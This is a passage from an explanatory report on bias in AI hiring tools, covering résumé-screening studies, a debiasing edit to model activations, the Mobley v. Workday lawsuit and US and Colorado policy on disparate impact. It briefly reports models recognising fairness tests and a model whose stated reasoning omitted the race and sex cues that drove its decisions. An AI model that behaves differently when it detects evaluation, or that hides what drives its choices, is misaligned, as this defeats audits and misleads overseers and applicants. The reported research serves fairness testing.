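The result for shortlisting does not hold for pay. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in the study by Gao and colleagues, estimated $899 more for men. The versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the adjectives were the same, three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter still gave higher estimates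 to résumés with a male name, title and pronouns, but only one of four models told to act as a senior expert did.

### Earlier results and realistic prompts

In the best-known early study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had language models rank résumés for a variety of jobs, as described in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). White-associated names did better overall, and according to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found "moderate" disparities by race and sex. Vohra and Ravikiran count this among the results that favour women and minorities.

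By 2025, it seemed that a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to discriminate could remove most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for short prompts. They then kept the instructions against bias and added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

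Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Adding Meta's company description raised the gap for Mistral Small from 2 points to 11 and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The description mentioned people "from all backgrounds", but removing all such phrases made little difference.

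Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex. The written reasoning never mentioned either and commented only on qualifications.

### Why the findings point in different directions

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which work differently from chat models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and search software ranks résumés by how closely their vectors match the job description's. A common measure for a résumé vector $u$ and a job vector $v$ is

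$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

An applicant's name is part of the résumé's text, so changing it changes the résumé's vector and can change its rank. Developers generally train chat models to avoid openly discriminatory answers, but embedding models usually lack this training. An employer that uses embedding search to find candidates therefore can't rely on reassuring test results from chat models.

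Gao and colleagues suggest that training against bias explains the change since GPT-3.5. They propose that developers first overcorrected, so that models favoured Black and female candidates, and then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's four models fit this pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, does not, since it favoured Black names by 1.6 points. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study examined only the models' answers, not their training.

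Asking a model to choose between two candidates, rather than score each one, can affect the results more than the candidates' backgrounds do. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés without names, in which community activities and interests signalled one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. When they forced the models to choose between two résumés, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, but the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés on a 100-point scale, scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points.

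Order effects appear in other studies too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias, including bias by Indian caste, in four models, but the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the models selected. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, coming first improved a résumé's rank by about a tenth of a position, at least as much as any racial or gender difference they measured. Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing ties, but an employer with one interview slot left has to choose. The employer can shuffle the résumés so that the advantage of coming first does not consistently go to one group.

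Differences between the résumés can also look like racial bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings for Black names seemed to fall by 0.32 points. They later found that their software had assigned Black names to weaker applications in that part of the study. Once they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points. A name can also suggest a person's income, education or nationality, so even a correctly matched test does not isolate race.

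That rewording result is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's findings. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded a short instruction, while Karvonen and Marks added information about the employer and made the task more selective. The newer study therefore leaves open whether a realistic prompt would also produce gaps in the newer models.

Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request to rank résumés was for. The models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time when the résumés were identical except for the names, but only 2% of the time when the résumés varied in quality. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on the résumés that varied in quality.

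A poor screener can also pass a paired test. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted every candidate, so there was no gap to measure. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore tests competence alongside bias. Roy and colleagues tested competence by adding and removing relevant qualifications, and found that numerical scores generally reflected the changes better than pass-or-fail decisions.

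### Removing the gap inside the model

Résumés with the names deleted still reveal much of the information that names do. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified the background each résumé was meant to suggest 76% of the time, even when the résumés had no names and all listed the same language. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

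Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ that tracks race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model processes a résumé, their method replaces its activation vector $v$ with

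$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the résumé's position along the race direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, every résumé moves to 2 along that direction and keeps its position along all perpendicular directions.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of artificial texts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. Nguyen and Tan had earlier removed about half of the racial bias in two small models, but their method did not transfer well to new prompts.

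The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model would need the developer to apply it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. The edit removes the influence of race and sex on how a model evaluates a résumé, but it doesn't remove differences in qualifications, so it would not narrow the gap in selection rates that Model 1 produces.

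### Learning from biased hiring decisions

Employers can also train a model on their own past decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired test of human employers to show how this can go wrong. In the original experiment, researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, varying the applicants' ages but keeping their skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

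Sariola and colleagues trained two conventional models, a random forest and a neural network, to predict these callbacks. To correct for age bias, they deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, which is a common remedy. They then compared the groups' rates of false positives, meaning applicants the model selected but the employer had not called back. The random forest's rate was 3.1 points lower for young applicants, so the remedy seemed to have overcorrected in favour of older ones.

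But the employers' decisions were themselves biased. Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each decision, then changed the labels most affected by age until callback rates in the test data were equal across age groups. Measured against the changed labels, the false positive rate for young applicants was 4.2 points higher with the same random forest and 9.5 points higher with the neural network.

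Their worked example shows how correcting the labels can widen the gap in false positive rates. Suppose employers rejected 100 young and 100 older applicants, and a model selected 30 of the young applicants and 20 of the older ones. The false positive rates are then 30% and 20%. Now suppose 20 other young applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. With corrected labels, the young group's rate rises to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved a callback, and the model selected 15 of those, the older group's rate falls to 5 out of 80, or 6.25%. The gap grows from 10 points to about 31, although the model's decisions are the same.

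The researchers wrote the résumés to be comparable, which justifies expecting equal callback rates. The experiment does not reveal which individual decisions were unfair, so the exact size of the gap depends on how well Sariola and colleagues guessed which ones were. Their models also predicted callbacks poorly. The random forest ranked an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training on repaired labels reduced its gap to 1.7 points but made it slightly less accurate still. An ordinary employer could not repair its labels this way, because its real applicants differ in ability as well as age.

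### What developers publish

Developers report some bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, lists tests of political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering under "bias and integrity". Anthropic used the same three headings in another card.

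The benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions. A typical item consists of a text about two people from different groups and a question about which of them did something. In some versions the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should reply that it is impossible to tell. When the text does contain the answer, the model should give it even if it contradicts a stereotype.

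None of the three tests hiring decisions. A model can correctly refuse to guess which of two people committed a theft and still give one of them a lower score for a job. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models that passed explicit bias tests still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes standard name tests for developers to report, which would address part of this problem.

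Even a good hiring test by the developer could not cover every employer's prompt, applicants and cut-off score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, concludes that none of the existing studies is a "portable fairness certificate". It cites *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. The audit followed candidates through seven stages, including decisions by agency staff and employers, and found that similar overall results for men and women could hide gaps by age, salary level and combinations of traits. The agency could not have fully checked the matching software by itself, because it lacked key information about how the software worked and how the vendor had tested it.

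## Mobley v. Workday and the US government's withdrawal from disparate impact

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, a California company that sells personnel systems to employers, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, and his case has become a closely watched test of whether US discrimination law applies to the makers of hiring software. While the case was in court, the federal government stopped enforcing disparate impact law and declared its own employment rules on the subject unconstitutional.

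### One applicant and 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College. His allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). From 2017 he applied for jobs in finance, IT support and customer service, including one that matched his existing contract work for Hewlett Packard. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests no person had read the application. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleged that people with depression tend to do worse on these tests. He claimed discrimination based on race, age and disability.

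Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Lin thought they did, and compared Mobley's record to that of 100 qualified applicants, all Black, over 40 and suffering from depression and anxiety, who all failed to get jobs with one employer.

That comparison favors Mobley because it treats 100 applications from one person like applications from 100 people. If 10% of applicants usually pass the first screen and each application is an independent draw, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 1 in 38,000. If 2% pass, the chance is 13%. The draws also aren't independent, since every employer saw much the same résumé. A long run of failures suggests that something about the résumé led the software or the recruiters to reject it, but doesn't show whether that was race, age,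 disability or something else. The allegations were enough to start a case, but winning it would take more evidence.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it found candidates for employers. But the statutes' definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer, and she ruled that a company can be liable as an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants.

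At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to consider a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person, since doing so would let an employer avoid the law by replacing an outside recruiter with a program.

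This rule does not cover most software makers. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin allowed the claim against Workday because Mobley alleged that its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. The maker of a general-purpose language model could be an agent or not, depending on what the employer asks the model to do and who built the screening system around it.

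Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but that knowledge does not establish intent to discriminate. The case therefore depends on disparate impact.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, which let other applicants aged 40 and over join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes the standard for preliminary approval as a low bar. Mobley had to allege a single policy that affected everyone, and Lin accepted Workday's use of its AI recommendation system as that policy. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice" to those affected (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

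Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley, and the case now includes claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law. The trade publication HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. Workday had earlier relied on decisions by two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the age claim.

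On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly rejected another attempt by Workday to narrow the case. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the California claims survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The ruling could matter well beyond California, since Lin held that the state's law can cover what Workday does there even when the applicant lives elsewhere. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. But she dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools to hire its own staff, both of which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

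The plaintiffs then asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is only a vendor and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job advert, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built these features on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined the collective. Lin will hear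 both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Who holds the numbers

The plaintiffs have to show a significant gap between groups, identify a practice and prove that it caused the gap. For the age claim, they need to know which applicants the software scored, their ages and scores, and whether they advanced. They also need to know how each employer had configured the software.

Employers hold most of these records. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand the data from them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, adds that some companies had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

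Workday has tested its software for bias, but Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers selected it and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. However, she ordered Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports, in which employers tell the government how many people of each race and sex work in each type of job. These may show what Workday knew about disparities in its own hiring, but they cover employees, not applicants, and do not give ages.

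Workday now uses these gaps in its defence. It points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants apply to each kind of employer.

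| | Under 40, advanced | 40 and over, advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 200 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Feature off | 200 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

The gap is much wider where the feature is on, but older applicants fail at similar rates, 88% there and 82% elsewhere, so statements from a few rejected people would look the same in both cases. The plaintiffs have to produce figures like those in the table, and even these would leave room for doubt, because employers that switch the feature on may differ in other ways. An expert with access to the software could get stronger evidence of what it does from a paired test, by submitting the same résumé with graduation years of 1995 and 2015 and comparing the scores.

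### Whether algorithms make disparate impact easier to prove

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that the main obstacle in cases like this is missing information rather than weak law. It gives three reasons for thinking that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human managers it was written for.

An algorithm is consistent because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager may judge identical résumés differently depending on mood or fatigue. It is also replicable, so an expert can run it again with a variable removed and measure how the gap between groups changes. Finally, it is "flat", meaning that it is one process with defined inputs and outputs, without a manager's mix of motives, habits and office culture. A plaintiff can therefore measure its effects without understanding how it works.

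These properties matter most when plaintiffs must identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court blocked a class action covering about 1.5 million people because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement, so no common practice linked their decisions. Kim and Eisler contrast this with Lin's 2025 ruling, in which the recommendation system was the common practice.

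The contrast with *Wal-Mart* may not hold up at the next hearing if every customer configures Workday's features differently and recruiters often ignore the scores. Language models pose a similar problem, because the racial gap can depend on the employer's prompt. Kim and Eisler's argument about testing is stronger, since testers can rerun a model with one fact changed, which they can't do with a manager's decision.

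They propose three ways to get the information. Courts would let testers who submit fictitious applications sue over algorithms, as the Supreme Court allowed for housing testers in 1982. Employers, lenders and landlords would report their algorithms' outcomes by group, in reports modeled on the EEO-1. Regulators would have a right to see the overall results, but not the source code. The reporting requirement and the regulators' access both depend on a government that wants the data.

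### The federal withdrawal

In 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss and cited its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order also told agencies to reconsider pending cases and existing court settlements, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections.

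In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The workers who had filed them could still sue, but they would have to pay for their own investigation.

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services followed in July 2026. Federal agencies had been the only enforcers since 2001, when the Supreme Court barred private plaintiffs from bringing disparate impact claims under Title VI.

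The Justice Department's opinion on employment followed on 9 June 2026, three days before its opinion on credit. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. They were still in effect when the Justice Department attacked them at length in its employment opinion. The EEOC also plans to end the EEO-1 reports, which would remove the model for Kim and Eisler's second proposal. In September 2026, Kim and Eisler still described the reports as a current requirement.

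### The Justice Department's argument

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them because of their race. The city could have justified its decision only with strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact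 case, and it had none.

The office argues that the law put New Haven in an impossible position. An employer whose test produces a racial gap risks a disparate impact lawsuit if it keeps the test, and commits disparate treatment if it drops the test because of the gap. It also argues that because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, the government may not pressure private employers to do so. In the office's view, disparate impact liability creates that pressure, because almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another and a quota is the safest way to avoid being sued.

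The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision on voting districts. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a ban on discriminatory results applies only when the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office reads Title VII the same way, as a tool for exposing hidden intent, and sets three requirements that change each step of the usual test.

| | Usual test | The office's reading |
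|---|---|---|
| The gap | The plaintiff proves that a practice caused it | The same, but the first complaint must already contain specific facts about the cause |
| The justification | The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business | Tests and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and a rational purpose is enough |
| The alternative | The plaintiff needs one only if the employer justifies the practice | The plaintiff must always show one that works equally well and costs no more |

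The second row would make the largest difference. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the presumptively job-related practices, and Duke Power lost *Griggs* over these two requirements. The office suggests that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given how the company had treated its Black employees, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it intended to discriminate. A presumption in employers' favor is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, which requires them to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related.

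The office has a stronger argument about the cost of proof. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study of whether test scores predict job performance, and few employers could produce these without a specialist. This is a good argument for simpler rules, but it is weaker evidence that employers respond with quotas, and the office gives no figures on how many do.

### What the opinion does not change

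The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Banks and colleagues, mostly law professors, stress that it cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments to Title VII. They add that *Callais* concerned voting districts and did not change the employment and housing laws. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can reverse the opinion.

The office borrows its description of disparate impact as an "evidentiary device" from a 2003 article by the law professor Richard Primus. Banks and colleagues point out that Primus concluded there that the Constitution does not forbid disparate impact laws.

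Their deeper objection is that a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would miss most discrimination by AI. A lender's model might rely on proxies for race, such as where people shop or bank, without anyone at the lender meaning to disadvantage Black applicants. Neither a test of intent nor a ban on racial classification would apply. The office could answer that there is no discrimination to remedy without intent, and this is their main disagreement.

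Banks and colleagues are not confident that their side will win. If the Supreme Court would not accept a clear instruction from Congress to consider racial effects in voting, they see little reason to expect it to treat the less explicit employment and housing laws more favorably.

Mobley's case can continue for now. The office expressly left age claims aside, because the Constitution gives age much less protection than race. Private plaintiffs brought the race and sex claims under Title VII, and the judge doesn't have to follow the opinion. The California claims rest on state law. Federal agencies can still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and some cases don't depend on disparate impact. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC claim that its software automatically rejected applicants because of their age.

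### Whether narrowing a gap is itself discrimination

The opinion raises the difficult question of whether a developer who picks a model because it has a smaller racial gap has discriminated against white applicants. Two screening models might make the same number of mistakes, like Models X and Y in the credit example, but differ in whom they select. The first selects far more white applicants than Black ones, and the second selects ten fewer white applicants and ten more Black ones than the first.

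Measuring the gap is legally the safest part of fairness testing. The office complains that the Guidelines push employers to examine nearly every practice by race, but it does not call the measurement unlawful. Its third requirement also depends on measurement, since a plaintiff must measure the gap under both the current practice and the alternative to show that the alternative's gap is smaller.

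Acting on the result is riskier. An employer that finds a racial gap might retrain its model on reweighted data, as Amsterdam did for nationality, or switch to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following the reasoning in *Ricci* could treat either step as racial discrimination. They cite a 2020 article by Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expected the law to treat most fairness corrections as affirmative action. Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that such corrections do not classify anyone by race and should not face the same scrutiny as affirmative action.

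The facts of *Ricci* support a narrower reading. New Haven threw out the results after the firefighters had studied for months and taken the exam, so particular people lost promotions they might have earned. The Court also said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A developer who compares two models before anyone has applied is much closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. Replacing a model after seeing who passed is closer to what New Haven did, and setting separate cut-off scores for each race would clearly be disparate treatment.

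The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this distinction. It says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. But it also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap can be evidence of discrimination. A developer who picks the second model because of its smaller gap has therefore discriminated under the first statement, but refusing that model could be used as evidence of discrimination under the second. The office does not explain how an employer should choose.

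A developer can reduce the risk by having another reason to change a model, such as that a variable is unrelated to the job or a label reflects biased ratings. Removing either may narrow the gap and improve the model's performance at its task. A developer choosing between two models that differ only in their gaps has no such reason.

The rulings in Mobley's case give companies a reason to keep their bias tests private. After the decision on Workday's data, Maatman and colleagues advised companies that use AI in hiring to run these tests under their lawyers' direction, so that privilege protects the results. A company that follows this advice can look for disparities without giving plaintiffs evidence, but applicants cannot learn what it found.

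## Algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's and the European Union's AI laws

US federal agencies no longer enforce disparate impact law, and most new rules on discrimination by algorithms come from the states and the European Union. Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 without enforcing it. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties on bias won't apply to hiring, credit or welfare systems until December 2027. Neither Colorado's law nor the AI Act specifies which rates a tester should compare.

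### The duties in Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. These traits included some that federal law mostly leaves out, such as veteran status and limited English proficiency. On a natural reading, "unlawful" limited the definition to gaps between groups that another state or federal law already prohibited, so the act created no fairness standard of its own. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

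Developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. A developer had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, how it had evaluated the system and what it had done to reduce discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, notify people that it was using the system, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Both had to report any algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

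Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. It had to cover the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any data used to customise it, and how the deployer informed people and monitored the system. It also had to analyse whether the system posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and describe the steps taken to reduce it. The only measurements the law required were "any metrics used to evaluate the performance and known limitations" of the system. An employer could have reported a model's overall accuracy and discussed discrimination in words, without comparing the model's results for men and women. New York City's law covers far fewer decisions but requires published impact ratios. In Colorado, only the attorney general had the right to see the assessments, on request.

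### A lawsuit and a replacement

Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. In April, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The Justice Department then moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

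Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department's complaint also objected to liability based on "statistics alone", which it said would push companies to design their products with race and sex in mind. This objection overstates what the law required, because under existing disparate impact law a statistical gap is only the first step of a claim, and a company can still justify the practice that caused it. The department's objection to the diversity exemption was stronger, because the exemption was in the law's text and had no counterpart for other purposes.

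No court had ruled on these arguments before Colorado agreed not to enforce the law. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, made that agreement on the day the department intervened, and the judge suspended the case within hours, as Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

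The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The bill does not mention algorithmic discrimination, and *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the bill drops the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. A deployer must give notice that it uses automated decision-making and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain what part the software played. The person affected can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer if it is "commercially reasonable".

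These rights help people whose records contain mistakes, but they do little to reveal gaps between groups. A rejected applicant who learns that software scored her work history still can't tell whether women do worse than men. The person who reviews her case sees only her file, and the law does not require anyone to compile results across applicants.

Colorado's law settles part of the question in Mobley's case against Workday, though only for Colorado. Developers as well as deployers can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, each according to its share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as the developer intended, and a contract can't shift either party's liability to the other. The law covers any software that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. It would probably cover a résumé score weighted equally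 with an interview and a work sample, although New York City's law does not cover such a score. Colorado's law excludes advertising and most decisions by health-care providers, so it would not cover Meta's ad delivery and would rarely apply to a hospital's risk score.

The 2024 duties seem to have formally begun on 30 June 2026, because most of the replacement law doesn't take effect until January. They have no force in practice, since only the attorney general could enforce them. When Weiser published draft rules for the new law in October, he promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise isn't binding, and asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules.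 Colorado's general ban on discrimination applies throughout.

### Whether such rules make models give false results

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, had already singled out the 2024 law, claiming that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that no protected group does worse than others. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

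The FTC (2026) responded with a proposed policy statement, open for comment until 31 July. The statement used Colorado as its example of a state that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. Colorado had passed the replacement by then, as Stateline reported. In a joint reply, State Attorneys General (2026) argued that models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a feature, not a bug". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, added that the federal government can override state AI laws only through legislation.

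The order's claim is true of some corrections. Suppose a calibrated score gives a group of defendants a 40% risk of reoffending, and a developer lowers it to 30% to equalize false positive rates. The new number is false, because 40% of those people will still reoffend. When base rates differ, a law that required equal selection rates or equal error rates from every model would often force developers to make changes like this or accept less accurate decisions.

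But many corrections don't make anything less true. When the maker of the health-care score tried replacing cost with an index of cost and health, the new score better identified who was sick. Choosing between two credit models that make equally many mistakes doesn't falsify anything either, nor does changing a lender's cut-off, which is a policy and can't be true or false. Colorado's law also did not require equal rates, since it covered only unlawful impact. Companies unsure of what counted as unlawful might still have overcorrected to be safe, and the vagueness of "reasonable care" would have encouraged this, but the order gives no example of a company that did so.

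### Colorado's test for insurers and Texas's test of intent

Colorado's rules for insurers are much more specific. They rest on a separate 2021 law, which bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit records or purchasing habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome beyond what the data's relationship to insurance costs can reasonably explain. Both of Colorado's AI laws treat insurers subject to this law as compliant in their insurance business.

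A Colorado regulation requires insurers to document how they test for such outcomes but lets them choose the method. It has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft that prescribed a testing method for life insurers, but it had not finalized the draft when it extended the regulation to car and health insurers two years later.

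Under the draft, an insurer estimates each applicant's race from their first name, surname and address, using a variant of the BISG method that lenders use. It then compares Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants on approval rate and price per $1,000 of cover. The comparison may adjust only for the type and size of the policy and for age, sex and tobacco use. If a gap is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in price, the insurer has to test whether the outside data contributed to it.

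Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 10,000 white applicants and 86% of 1,000 Black applicants. The gap is statistically significant ($z$ is about 4) but too small to require further tests. If the insurer approved 84% of the Black applicants, it would have to investigate, although the impact ratio would be 0.93, far above the four-fifths threshold. A limit in percentage points is stricter for a business that accepts most applicants than for one that accepts few, where approval rates of 10% and 6% would pass despite a ratio of 0.6.

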